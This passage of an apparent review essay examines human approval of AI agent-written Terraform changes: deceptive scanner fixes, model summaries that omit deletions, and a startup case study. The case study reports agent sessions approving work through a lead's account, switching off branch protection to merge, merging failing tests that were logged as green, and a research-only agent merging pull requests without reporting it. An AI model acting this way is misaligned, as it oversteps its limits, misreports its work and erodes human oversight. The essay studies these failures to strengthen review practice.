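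Alsaid and colleagues write that these deceptive fixes pass all their automated tests, but they also report that nine of Gemini's ten introduced a new scanner finding. If so, a full scan would have shown the approver that something had changed. That would be weak evidence of deception, because 10 of the 23 sound repairs of planted defects also introduced new findings.

No one in the study had to approve a repair, and the annotators knew they were looking for this kind of gap. The results therefore show the gaps that passing checks can miss, but not how often approvers overlook them.

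The study also considers only security. The researchers created the plans with made-up credentials and never contacted a cloud account, so there was no existing database for a plan to replace. By their definitions, the one-line encryption fix would count as a sound repair because it removes the finding and makes the file describe an encrypted database.

### What reviewers say they rely on

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same 239 practitioners as the group's other paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* The researchers asked respondents what most often convinces them that they have verified a change enough to approve it, and what they usually do if they remain unsure about part of it. They answered separately for changes by people and changes generated mainly by AI.

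| | Change by a person | Change by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Enough to approve: own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Enough to approve: an explanation from the author or prompter | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| If uncertain: approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If uncertain: block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

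Judging by these answers, fewer reviewers are convinced by passing tests when AI wrote the code. When checking complicated logic, 65.0% of respondents run or inspect tests for an AI's change, compared with 52.1% for a person's, but only 15.0% would trust the AI's output because the tests pass. Of the 158 respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve and explained why, 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence, including tests. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

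Passing a scanner's rules is better evidence than passing tests the agent wrote, because the agent can't choose what the rules cover. TerraProbe shows that a model can still satisfy a rule without fixing the problem. Respondents who reason through the critical cases themselves should be more likely to notice when this happens.

Respondents may not keep to this stricter standard when the review queue grows, and reviewers can apply it only if they realise that an agent wrote the change. Of the agent-written infrastructure changes that Barrak and colleagues detected, 72% came from the account of a person or an ordinary bot. A reviewer who misses the agent's traces in the commits would presumably apply the standard for a colleague's work, under which tests are the most common reason to approve.

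Telling reviewers that AI was involved may not be enough to make them more critical either. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the page described the author as a junior or principal engineer and whether it said the author had used AI, so any consistent difference in ratings had to come from these labels.

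The AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author. However, they rated identical code as higher in quality, more readable and more secure when its author was presented as a principal engineer, and they rated that author as more competent. The differences were modest, at 0.15 standard deviations for the code and 0.18 for the author's competence, and were about the same among senior and junior reviewers.

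Butler and colleagues attribute the result for AI to familiarity, since 97.8% of participants used AI to write code themselves. They cite a study at a Chinese technology company in which only reviewers who had not adopted AI thought less of colleagues who used it. Some participants may also not have noticed the label, which was part of a short commit message.

This doesn't contradict the survey, because Butler and colleagues described a human author who had used AI, while Rahman and colleagues asked about changes that AI had mostly generated. Their paper also summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling the author as a person or an AI made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

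Butler and colleagues found that neither label changed ratings or the number of comments. They did not report whether engineers found more of the planted bugs under one label than another, so the effect of seniority on scrutiny remains uncertain. If seniority does lower scrutiny, an agent working from a principal engineer's account would benefit from the engineer's reputation. An approver might then be reassured by a senior name and a passing scan, though neither indicates whether the plan replaces a database.

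### Whether checks free people to judge intent

Kamalı and colleagues' history of code review gives some support to HashiCorp and Scalr's argument that running checks first saves people's effort for judgment. By the 2010s, over 90% of the GitHub projects in one study ran automated builds or tests on proposed changes. These caught trivial problems before a person looked, so maintainers could concentrate on design and architecture. Another study found that projects discovered more issues after adopting such checks.

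These are good reasons to run the checks, but weaker evidence about what happens to the reviewer's attention. A project that introduces automated tests may be improving its other practices at the same time, and the tests may have found the extra issues. The research also describes projects in which people, rather than AI agents, wrote the code.

Skitka's experiment tested more directly whether automated help frees attention for other work. Students with the monitoring aid were not significantly better than those without it at keeping the circle on the target, and both groups rated the task as equally difficult. Tufano's developers likewise saved no time, even when they were given a complete and correct review.

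A survey by Rahman and colleagues suggests that reviewers spend relatively less time understanding the intent of a change, and relatively more running the code, when an AI wrote it. Respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time each takes, with 1 meaning the most. Understanding intent from the change's description had an average rank of 2.98 for changes written by people and 4.01 for those written by AI. Judging design and maintainability also ranked lower for AI-written changes, while running the code locally moved up from 5.98 to 4.91. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that reviewers asked fewer questions about purpose when commenting on agents' code.

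Ranks show only relative priorities, and the survey compared human and AI authors, not reviews with and without checks. A reviewer may also skip an agent's description because it is unreliable, and work out the intent from the code or the surrounding files. Respondents did rank inspecting the surrounding context higher for AI-written changes. Still, the answers suggest that many reviewers repeat the validation themselves because they don't trust the checks enough to rely on them.

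Running code locally may be the best way to find out whether it works. An engineer who reruns the scan on the encryption fix, however, will get the same correct pass, and only the plan will show the replacement.

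## Whether model-written summaries report destructive actions

The plan shows the replacement, but an approver who is short on time may read a summary instead of a long plan. A language model often writes that summary. Either the agent that made the change describes it in the pull request, or a separate tool sends the plan to a model and posts the reply for the approver. Such a summary can leave out the deletion even if every sentence in it is accurate.

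### How a summary comes to leave out a deletion

An agent can write its description of a change from its instructions and its own diff, without seeing a plan. For the `orders` database it might write, "Enables encryption at rest to resolve a high-severity scanner finding." That describes the added line correctly. GitHub's Copilot also summarises the changes in a pull request. According to GitHub, it ignores any text already in the description, so its summary would not reflect an engineer's reminder there to take a snapshot first.

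A capable model may know from its training that AWS cannot encrypt an existing RDS database in place, and may add a warning. It could not do this for the database that a team had restored from an unencrypted snapshot, because the files did not match the real database. A model would need the plan to report that deletion.

A tool that sends the plan to a model may truncate it first. Terrateam's product runs Terraform from pull requests, and its *AI Integrations* documentation advises users to truncate large plans before sending them to a model. It describes a default limit of 30,000 characters, though its example scripts send the whole results file. At 50 characters a line, the limit is 600 lines. The 540-line plan that adds a label to 60 servers would just fit, but a plan that also changed their disks probably wouldn't.

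Terraform orders a plan by module and resource name, not by risk. If the `orders` database is in a module called `storage` and the servers are in one called `compute`, the database comes after the servers. A script that keeps only the start of the plan would cut the database's entry and the count of deletions, which Terraform prints last. The model would then summarise 60 server changes accurately, with no sign that anything was missing unless the script added a note. The models in Terrateam's scripts accept far more than 30,000 characters, so a team can avoid most of this problem by raising the limit.

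Even with the whole plan, a model can describe what a change is for and leave out what it does. Terrateam's example prompt asks for the changes, any risks or errors, and anything that deserves the reviewer's attention, and it ends with "Be concise." Both of these sentences would be true of the encryption fix:

- "Encrypts the orders database."
- "Deletes the orders database without a final snapshot and creates an empty, encrypted one."

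The first summary is shorter and matches the title of the pull request. A middle version, "Replaces the orders database with an encrypted one," reports the replacement, but an approver who doesn't know Terraform well might assume that the data is copied to the new database.

A model that reads the printed plan can't confidently report that a database will be deleted without a final snapshot, because Terraform hides unchanged settings there, including `skip_final_snapshot = true`. Scalr warns that a summary may omit the one attribute that makes a replacement dangerous. Here, that attribute is also missing from the model's input.

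Finally, a summary can hide one replacement among many routine ones. For the plan that also moves 60 servers to a newer machine image, a model might write, "Replaces 61 resources to roll out the new image and enables database encryption." The count includes the database, but an approver would take it for another server. Two of Terrateam's three example scripts also cap the model's reply at 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. If naming a resource and its action takes about 15 tokens, listing all 61 replacements would take about 900, so a model asked to be concise may well group them.

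### Whether agents' descriptions match their code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how often agents' pull request descriptions disagree with their diffs. They started with 33,596 pull requests from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars and kept the 23,247 that were closed, came from projects with a permissive licence and belonged to one of six common types of task. OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code wrote the pull requests.

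The researchers gave each description a score from 0 to 1 using three signals. The first, s₁, is whether its length suits the amount of code changed. The second, s₂, is whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests, are among the files changed. The third, s₃, is whether its wording fits the type of task:

s = 0.3·s₁ + 0.4·s₂ + 0.3·s₃

The researchers counted a pull request as inconsistent if it scored below 0.61, a threshold they chose using 600 pull requests that two of them had labelled by hand. By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) were inconsistent.

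The true share could well be higher. Among the hand-labelled pull requests, the score detected only 55% of the mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were not mismatches. The researchers also counted partly accurate descriptions as accurate when they calculated the rate.

Two researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions into eight types. In the most common type, at 45.4%, the description listed changes the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were boilerplate or placeholders. A description that omits a deletion most resembles the second type, which made up 40.5% of the mismatches in refactoring work. Renaming a Terraform resource is refactoring, and it deletes the resource unless the code includes a `moved` block.

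However, Gong and colleagues compared descriptions with diffs, not with plans. The agent's sentence about the encryption fix is about the right length for the change, mentions the right kind of file and fits the type of task, so it should pass on all three signals. "Rename `orders` to `orders_db` for consistency" should pass as well. The 1.7% therefore doesn't estimate how often descriptions leave out deletions that appear only in the plan.

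Maintainers merged 28.3% of the inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. This looks like good evidence that reviewers catch bad descriptions, but much of the gap comes from one agent:

| Agent | Inconsistent pull requests | Share of the agent's pull requests | Merged, if inconsistent | Merged, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
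| Cursor | 31 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |

Copilot wrote more than half of the inconsistent pull requests, and maintainers merged only eight of those. Many were probably abandoned drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, maintainers merged about 62% of the inconsistent pull requests and 82% of the others. The merge rate for inconsistent pull requests was still lower after controlling for agent, task type and size, so Copilot alone doesn't explain the difference.

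Maintainers took 55.8 hours on average to merge inconsistent pull requests, compared with 16.0 for the others. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per pull request, but this is waiting time, and nobody recorded how long reviewers worked. Only 115 inconsistent pull requests were merged. Those from Codex clearly took longer than its other pull requests, while the few from Copilot, Devin and Claude Code were merged faster than those agents' other work, which could be chance. Inconsistent pull requests also received slightly fewer reviews and comments, so the longer wait doesn't seem to reflect closer examination.

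Reviewers can find these mismatches by comparing the description with the diff. This comparison would reassure them about the `orders` database, because the description and the diff agree there.

### How agents' descriptions compare with people's

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, used the same collection of agents' pull requests and added 6,618 by people. To compare descriptions, they drew random samples of 647 and 571. They had a model turn each text into numbers representing its meaning, and measured how close two texts were on a scale where 1 means identical.

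A pull request can contain several commits, each with its own short message. Agents' pull request descriptions scored 0.86 for closeness to their commit messages, while people's scored 0.88. For single commits, the researchers had another model write a message from the diff alone. Agents' commit messages were closer to that message than people's were, scoring 0.72 against 0.68. GPT-4o also rated the commit messages, giving agents a median of 4 out of 10 and people 2.

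The gaps are small but too consistent to be due to chance. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single commits precisely but are worse at summarizing several together. The best predictor of a good description was the length of the agent's commit messages, which they take as a sign that agents assemble descriptions from their commits without reasoning about the change as a whole. An agent that changed the machine image in one commit and encrypted the database in another might therefore list both edits correctly but miss their combined effect.

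Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that similar texts need not be factually correct. If an agent omits a deletion from both the description and the commit message, the two can still match. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer agents may write better descriptions.

Research has found invented content in about half of model-generated code reviews and a fifth of model-generated commit messages. Leaving out a real deletion is worse than inventing one, because the summary then gives the approver no reason to open the plan. An invented deletion would take the approver only a few minutes to check against the plan.

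### How descriptions shape a review

A misleading description matters less if reviewers pay little attention to it. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) looked for links between what a description contains and how the review goes. They collected 22 guides on writing descriptions and identified eight recommended elements, such as the purpose of the change, an explanation of the code and an account of the tests. They then analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects, chosen from a dataset that ends in 2019, before coding agents.

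Most elements of the description had a negligible connection with the outcome. The odds of a merge were 12% to 20% higher when the description explained the code changes, and 64% to 72% higher when the author asked for a particular kind of feedback. Reviewers also commented more when the author made such a request. The researchers could not show that the request caused either increase, since authors who ask for specific feedback may differ in other ways.

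Developers value descriptions more than these links suggest. Of the 57 who gave valid answers to the researchers' survey, 60% called descriptions very or extremely important, mainly because they help reviewers understand a change and later serve as a record of it. Reviewers may rely on a description to understand a change even if the description has little effect on whether they merge it.

None of the eight elements covers what the change will do to a running system. An agent could follow every guide, describe the encryption fix in full and still leave out the deletion. The finding about feedback suggests ending the description with a direct question, such as "Is it acceptable to lose the data in `orders`?", but the agent would need to have read the plan to know to ask it.

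### What the products give the model

HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, doesn't seem to have its own plan summary. HashiCorp's *Changelog*, which covers the service's new features from May 2025, lists none. Customers can add one through a run task, which sends a run to an outside service at a set stage and waits for a result. HashiCorp's *Terracotta AI* describes a partner company's run task that adds AI checks and summaries before an apply.

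HashiCorp's Terraform Plan Analyzer passes the plan to a model on Amazon's Bedrock service. Truth in IT's *AI-Powered Terraform Plan Analysis with Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a write-up of a HashiCorp video, reports that the analysis takes 15 to 30 seconds. In the video's two demonstration examples, the model flagged open database ports and publicly accessible storage. The write-up does not mention a planned deletion in either example.

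*Terraform Plan Analyzer を利用して Terraform Plan の内容を要約してみた* (たかくに, 2025), a post by an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, shows a Terraform plan and a model's summary of it. The plan would create resources for a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that runs containerised programs. Under a heading for resources that Terraform would replace or delete, the model correctly wrote that there were none. The plan's count was "54 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy."

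The model also wrote, incorrectly, that the plan would create a new private network and build everything from scratch. The log shows Terraform reading an existing network, and the plan attaches new resources to it by its identifier. The mistake did no harm here, but it shows that a model given a plan can confuse what already exists with what Terraform is about to create. An approver needs that distinction to understand a replacement.

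The heading is a good idea because it makes the model address deletions in every summary. But it also makes an error more harmful, since an approver who reads that nothing will be deleted has less reason to check than one whose summary doesn't mention deletions. The plan in たかくに's example had no deletions, so the example doesn't show how the model would have handled one.

The post also lists the tool's safety settings. If the input contains a password or an AWS key, a filter blocks it and returns a message that no response is available, which an approver would notice. The filter for planted instructions was set to "NONE". Whoever writes a change chooses the resource names, labels and descriptions that appear in the plan, so text in any of these could steer the summary. HashiCorp may have changed the settings since.

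Other products differ in when they offer a summary and in what the model reads:

- env zero, which runs Terraform for its customers, offered plan summaries as a beta in April 2025, according to env zero's *Whats New* (2025). The user has to click a "Summarize" button on a successful plan. env zero's *AI-Powered Summarization and Error Insights* lists the plan file among the model's inputs and explains how the company protects customers' data, but it gives no warning that a summary may be wrong or incomplete.
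- Spacelift, a competitor, documents its summaries as a way to explain failed runs from their logs, while a plan that awaits approval has succeeded. Elsewhere Spacelift advertises them for any run. Spacelift's *AI* warns that results vary because the model is non-deterministic, so the same plan could produce a summary with the deletion one time and without it the next.
- Atmos Pro, a tool from the company Cloud Posse, can put one summary of all the affected infrastructure into a pull request comment. In the announcement, Osterman (2026), in *AI Summary in your GitHub PR comments*, writes that reviewers will no longer have to scan rows of "no changes" to find the part that matters. The totals beneath the summary count components that changed, failed, stayed the same or were skipped, so a component whose database Terraform will destroy counts simply as changed.

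General-purpose tools for describing pull requests are even less connected to the plan. One team at Google Cloud attaches an AI-written guide to every pull request that lists the changes and possible points of breakage and assesses the risk. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, says these guides help reviewers focus on what matters, but does not describe what input the model gets or how often it misses a risk. If the model gets only the diff, its assessment of the encryption fix depends on what it learned about RDS in training.

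Atlassian tells users of Bitbucket, its code-hosting service, that a generated pull request description is "just a starting point" for them to edit. That warning goes to the author, and the approver who reads the description may not know that a model wrote it. When the author is also an agent, there may be nobody to edit the description.

HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI-driven infrastructure* lists writing Terraform, explaining changes and summarising results as useful work an agent may do. It separates this work from the gate that decides whether a change goes ahead, and does so more clearly than most vendors.

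### Why the omission rate is unknown

None of these vendors reports how often its summaries omit a planned deletion, and none of the three studies of pull request descriptions compared the descriptions with a plan, so the omission rate for destructive actions is unmeasured. The causes above explain how a summary can omit a deletion, but not whether this happens in one summary in five or one in a thousand. Current models may well report a single database replacement in a short plan nearly every time.

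How often summaries report deletions would be fairly easy to measure, because Terraform's machine-readable plan lists them. A researcher could collect plans with known deletions, have several models summarise each one many times, and count how often a summary reports every deletion. Varying the plan's length, the deletion's position and the number of routine replacements around it would show how each affects the rate. A summary should count only if it says that the resources will be deleted. For example, "enables encryption on orders" names the database without reporting its deletion.

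### Listing deletions with ordinary code

A team doesn't have to wait for that measurement, because no language model is needed to find the deletions. HCP Terraform already counts them. HashiCorp's *Plans API reference* shows separate totals for additions, changes and destructions, with a link to the full plan as JSON. For a saved plan outside that service, a short command will print each deletion:

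```
terraform show -json plan.tfplan |
  jq -r '.resource_changes[]
    | select(any(.change.actions[]; . == "delete"))
    | "\(.change.actions | join("+"))  \(.address)  \(.action_reason // "")"'
```

The first line converts the plan to JSON. The rest, written for the common tool jq, goes through the planned changes, keeps those whose list of actions includes "delete", and prints the actions, the address and Terraform's reason. For the encryption fix the output is one line:

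```
delete+create  aws_db_instance.orders  replace_because_cannot_update
```

The program applies the same rule to every entry, however many there are, gives the same output each time, and doesn't describe the purpose of the change. Instructions planted in a label can't make it skip a line. The list should go above any model-written text, since developers who start from an automated review tend to focus on what it points out. The model can then explain the deletions, and a second check can flag any listed address that the model's text omits. Gong and colleagues recommend a similar step, in which a program compares descriptions with the code before anyone reviews them.

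The script has to run on the saved plan that Terraform will apply, or the list may be out of date. It also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Terrateam suggests keeping its summary script in the repository, where an agent could edit it in the same pull request as the infrastructure change. The JSON plan can contain passwords, so the script should publish only the fields that the approver needs.

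A complete list can still be too long to be useful. For the plan that replaces 60 servers and one database, it would have 61 lines. Code can put stateful resources first, but someone has to keep a separate list of the resource types that hold data and update it as the cloud provider adds new ones. Treating unlisted types as stateful is a sensible default, because a missing type then causes an unnecessary warning instead of hiding a deletion.

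The list also doesn't show whether the data would survive. Unlike the printed plan, the JSON includes unchanged settings, so the script could print `skip_final_snapshot` and the backup settings beside each database, but again, someone has to know beforehand which settings matter for each type. A model could be more useful here, because it can point out a dangerous combination that nobody thought to put in the script.

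The script would miss harm that doesn't come from a planned deletion, such as harm from Terraform's calls to external systems or from in-place changes. For example, an agent could switch off deletion protection on the `orders` database in one pull request, which Terraform would count as "1 to change", and another change could delete the database a week later. The list would include only the deletion, and the protection would already be off by then.

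The list gives a resource address and a reason for each deletion it includes. The approver still has to know that `aws_db_instance.orders` is the production database, that it holds the only copy of last year's sales data, and that the engineer who asked for encryption did not mean to delete that data.

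## Whose decision a recorded approval is

An approver who knows all this leaves the same record as one who clicks through a queue. When an account approves a pull request, GitHub stores the account's name, the version of the code, the time and the verdict. HashiCorp and Scalr want such records so that an organisation can find out after a failure who let a change through. That works only if a person gave the approval, and coding agents often use the accounts of the people who run them.

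*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) distinguishes endorsement, which is clear acceptance of a particular change, from accountability, which is responsibility for the code once it is in use. A team can be accountable for a change that nobody endorsed, for example when the repository's rules merge it automatically. Someone at the company would have to answer for the loss of the `orders` database no matter who approved the encryption fix. An approval is also supposed to show endorsement.

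### Agents that worked through the lead's account

Bashi AI is a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' finances for credit funds. Its engineering team consists of a technical lead, Adam Manji, and two engineers. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines all 786 pull requests that the company merged into its product repository, which also holds its infrastructure code, between July 21 and October 16, 2026. Agents contributed to at least 657 of them (83.6%), judging by markers in the commits and by which account opened the pull request.

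Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another coordinated the work and ran the merges. All of them used Manji's GitHub login, which could also change the repository's protection settings.

Bashi AI's merge gate required an account other than the author's to approve the pull request and a check named `test` to pass. GitHub cancelled an approval if the code changed afterwards. The gate covered the main branch and the production branch, from which the company deployed automatically, but not the branches where agents built up their work.

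The company tightened the gate in steps. Until September 27, administrators could merge without approval and usually did. From September 28 to October 2, the team worked under the approval rule but suspended it for some merges during a security repair. From October 3, the rule stayed in force. Manji used GitHub's stored records to work out which merges had met the gate's requirements. A merge met them if another account had approved the exact version merged, and if the check had started, finished and passed on that version before the merge.

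| Period | Merges, without dependency bots | Merges that met the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to September 27 | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from October 3 | 273 | 267 (98%) |
| Enforced, into the main branch only | 263 | 263 (100%) |

An auditor who saw only the last row would conclude that the control worked perfectly.

Manji then searched the saved transcripts of the agent sessions for every command that could approve or merge a pull request. A direct command counted as the source of an approval or merge that GitHub recorded within ten minutes. For scripts that waited for checks before merging, the limit was four hours. Manji checked 15 matched approvals and 15 matched merges by hand and found one error, a merge that a different agent command had carried out. The transcripts went back only to September 14 because Claude Code deletes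 them after about 30 days, but they covered the whole transition and enforced periods.

In those two periods Manji's account approved 86 pull requests, not counting those from dependency bots, and an agent session had submitted every one of the approvals. This table shows what the 263 merges into the main branch rested on:

| Source of the valid approval | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
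| An engineer's account | Manji's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's account only, through an agent session | An engineer's account, with traces of an agent | 57 |
| Manji's account only, through an agent session | An engineer's account, without such traces | 14 |

The last two rows add up to 71 merges, or 27%. In 57 of them, an agent had written or helped write the change and another agent had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one colleague approving another's work.

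### Why the 71 merges do not prove that nobody decided

A transcript shows that an agent issued the approval command, but not who made the decision. Manji made some of these decisions personally and had a session pass them on, and left others to sessions told to review the code critically. Manji didn't note who made each one, so nobody can now tell which of the 71 decisions a person made.

The uncertainty matters because 57 of the sessions' 88 approval commands ran a script that approved a pull request only if every check on its latest version had passed. The session also had a model review the code beforehand. If the encryption fix for the `orders` database had gone through this process, its scan would have passed. Unless the model noticed that the fix replaces the database, GitHub would have recorded that the technical lead approved a change that deletes it.

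The other 192 merges rested on an engineer's approval, but people may not have reviewed all of them. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and one engineer reported using review agents too.

### Where the gate failed

Agents also changed the approval rule. On September 25 a session extended the rule to administrators, and about an hour later another session lifted it. That second session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule. On September 29 a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. From September 30 the merge script switched off the rule for administrators before each merge and switched it back on right afterwards, under an emergency change the company had recorded.

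Seventeen merges into the main or production branch bypassed the approval gate that week. Another account approved 13 of them afterwards, and 4 were never approved. Agent sessions issued every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts, though a person may have told them to make some of those changes. A session could use the same login to approve a change or to remove the approval requirement.

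On October 1 the merge script made a different mistake. With enforcement off, only the script was still checking test results. After a failed job was rerun, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the required check on the latest version, and it merged four pull requests as passing. Three had a failed `test` run, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The company's change log recorded all four as green. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the changes may have been harmless, but anyone who relied on the log would have believed that the tests had passed.

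Written instructions didn't reliably restrain the agents either. On August 19, an agent that Manji had started for research, with orders to report and take no action, merged two pull requests. Its report did not mention the merges, and the team discovered them through a routine query. Of the 45 standing corrections that the team wrote for its agents between September 21 and October 8, only 3 were backed by a technical mechanism and 7 were partly backed by one. The other 35 were only text, which a later session might not have in its context.

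In another case the agents broke no rule. On October 14 they had a redesign ready as a stack of eight pull requests, each built on the one below. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then used Manji's account to merge the upper seven into one another in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the code beneath it, so six of the approvals were for versions that were no longer the latest. The checks on the new versions started only 8 to 11 minutes later, and all passed. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, needed a new approval and a new check before it could enter the main branch, and it got both. But GitHub's record doesn't show whether the engineer looked at the combined change as closely as at its parts.

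### What the two engineers read

Manji asked the engineers how far they agreed that they read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. One, whom Manji calls E1, gave 3 out of 5, and the other gave 4. E1 has review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then reads their findings and the exact text of the review before posting it, and decides whether to block the change. E1 also leaves "infrastructure plan counts" to agents and automated checks. If these are the totals that Terraform prints at the end of a plan, E1 would learn that the encryption fix destroys something only if an agent mentioned it.

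Both engineers said review mattered when they tested a change against something other than its text. E1 ran one agent-built test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated check had passed. E2's reviews helped "when I tested the reviewed changes against something outside the diff", and added little when E2 read only the diff. For the `orders` database, that would mean checking the plan and the real AWS account. Two people's answers can't establish a rule, but they describe what a person adds more specifically than most arguments for approval do.

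E1 got the least out of re-approving code that had not changed, which took "close to zero effort". GitHub's safeguard causes many of these requests because it cancels an approval when the code changes afterwards. It cancelled 106 approvals during the transition and enforced periods, and in 29 of those cases the only change was an update from the main branch. This keeps each approval tied to the right version, but people also have to approve again when there is little left to decide, and that kind of repetition dulls attention.

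A recorded approval can also leave out the reviewer's conditions. On October 16, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", that someone fix a figure which would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged them without the fix. Similarly, an engineer who writes "approved, if there is a snapshot first" under the encryption fix would satisfy the gate even if nobody took the snapshot.

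### How far the case carries

The study covers one firm, Bashi AI, which has three engineers and one repository and enforced the gate for only two weeks before the study ended. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator's rights, chose which incidents to record, managed both of the engineers who answered the questions, and wrote the paper with help from Claude. The agents wrote part of the change log used to date some events. The company keeps the product code and the transcripts private, so outsiders can't check them, and no auditor has assessed the evidence.

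An author in this position would be more likely to understate the problem than exaggerate it, because the findings embarrass the company shortly before an audit. The main counts also come from GitHub's records and saved commands, which are better evidence than memory. It is unknown how often agents elsewhere approve changes through people's accounts. Manji cites one other project, which gave its agent a separate identity in October 2026 after finding the same problem. Barrak and colleagues found that most agent-written infrastructure changes come from a person's or an ordinary bot's account. This shows that sharing accounts is common when agents open pull requests, but the finding doesn't cover approvals.

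### Counting reviewers on GitHub

Studies of public repositories are much larger, but they use the account to infer who acted. Chung and Hassan followed 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools from opening to close, nearly all from 2025. With Cursor, Devin and Copilot, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests, but accounts that appeared to belong to people performed almost all the merges. Only 54 merges, 0.24% of the total, came from an account that the researchers classed as automated. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change before a bot merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review.

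Chung and Hassan treat those 21 as an upper limit on merges that agents decided by themselves, and warn that logs record who carried out a merge, not who decided on it. Their method can also miss merges by agents. At Bashi AI, it would have counted Manji's account as human, although agent sessions issued or scheduled at least 286 of the company's 332 merges in the transition and enforced periods. The 21 are therefore an upper limit only where agents use their own accounts.

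In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from other agents, and 15.9% had some human participation. But in projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, human participation in review was nearly the same for agents' pull requests (30.1%) as for people's (30.8%), counting unreviewed pull requests as zero.

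In those projects, people reviewed without any agent's help in 25.2% of the reviewed pull requests by human authors and 8.1% of those by agents. Commands to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, made up 25.9% of people's comments on agents' work and 1.6% of their comments on human work. A person may give such a command after reading the change carefully or without doing so.

Duma and colleagues could not see silent approvals and counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed. That may hide a lot of human reading, since about half the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied received only a silent approval. The count could also err in the other direction, because a review that an agent drafted and E1 posted would count as human. Duma and colleagues' "human review" category also includes comments as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Such counts, like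 merge rates, do not measure how closely anyone read. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review appear identical in their data.

### Whether the agent is the author or a tool

The number of independent reviews depends on a choice made before counting. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) mainly set out to build a theory of code review from 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads, because their own analysis of GitHub data had given contradictory answers. For the GitHub analysis, they drew 3,000 projects that contained both agent-written and human-written pull requests, retrieved 2,860 of them with their full history up to February 2026, and recorded which people took part in each review. The table shows averages across projects, so each project counts equally, whatever its size. The last two rows come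 from adding up the others.

| People who took part in the review of a merged pull request | Agent's pull request | Person's pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| **Independent review, if the agent is the author** | **65.5%** | **48.0%** |
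| **Independent review, if the agent is a tool** | **25.4%** | **48.0%** |

The result depends on how the second row is counted. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix the encryption finding, reads its pull request and merges it. If the agent is the author, the engineer is an independent reviewer, and independent review is more common for agents' work than for people's. If the agent is a tool, the engineer has checked their own work, and independent review is about half as common for agents' work as for people's.

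Agarwal and colleagues regard both choices as defensible. The better one depends on which mistake the review should catch. The engineer who wrote the request can check for the agent's slips, such as a misspelled setting or an edit to the wrong file. But if that engineer believes that encrypting the `orders` database takes only one line, they will probably see nothing wrong with a one-line change. Someone else might know about the replacement, or what the database holds. A second person still doesn't guarantee that the mistake will be caught, as the experiments with two-person cockpit crews showed.

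According to Manji, GitHub doesn't let the person who asked its Copilot coding agent for a change supply one of the change's required approvals. In effect, GitHub treats the requester as an author.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the 14% for human pull requests. In projects that merged some changes unreviewed, nobody reviewed 41% of agents' refactoring changes, compared with at most 14% for any kind of human change. The researchers suggest that maintainers skip reviewing changes they think are safe. In Terraform, those could include renames that delete resources.

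### What auditors and two-person rules ask for

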